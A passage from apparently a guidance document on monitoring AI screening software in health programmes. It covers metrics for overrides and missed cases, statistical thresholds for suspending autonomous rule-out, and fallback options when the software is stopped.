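| Overrides | Flags dismissed and unflagged people referred, with the number in each group who proved to have the disease | Quarterly, with outcomes updated yearly |
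| Completed referrals | Share of flagged people with a diagnosis or all-clear within 90 days, and the share who refused | Quarterly |
| Misses | Cases found by audit and by registry, with the number of people checked and the upper limit | Yearly, by software version |
| Results by patient group | All of the above, with confidence intervals | Yearly, pooled over several years |

A low override rate is hard to interpret without outcomes, because it could reflect excellent software or inattentive readers. The programme should report the upper limit on misses even when the audit found none, because finding no missed cases in 200 people is compatible with 15 missed cases per 1,000.

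The programme should set its suspension rule in advance. The named person should stop the software on a machine if the share of people flagged there doubles or halves within a week without an explanation. They should also stop autonomous rule-out if the programme cannot produce its figures on missed cases, since the case for leaving images unread depends on those figures.

Suppose a programme tolerates 1 missed case per 1,000 unflagged people and checks 3,000 of them a year. It should expect to find about 3 missed cases. If it suspended rule-out only at 7 or more, it would suspend needlessly about 3% of the time, but it would fail to respond to a doubled miss rate about 60% of the time. A threshold of 5 would detect a doubled miss rate in about 70% of audits but give a false alarm in nearly 20%. I would use both thresholds. At 5 cases, the programme would investigate and temporarily have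 humans read a larger sample, and at 7 it would suspend rule-out.

The effect of suspending the software depends on what can replace it. A breast programme can return to two human readers if it has kept enough of them. An eye clinic with no specialist nearby would have to send people home unscreened, which might be worse than using software with twice its usual miss rate. Instead of suspending the software, the named person there might lower the threshold for recommending follow-up or shorten the time to the next test while the developer looks for the fault, and tell patients that a clear result is less certain than before.
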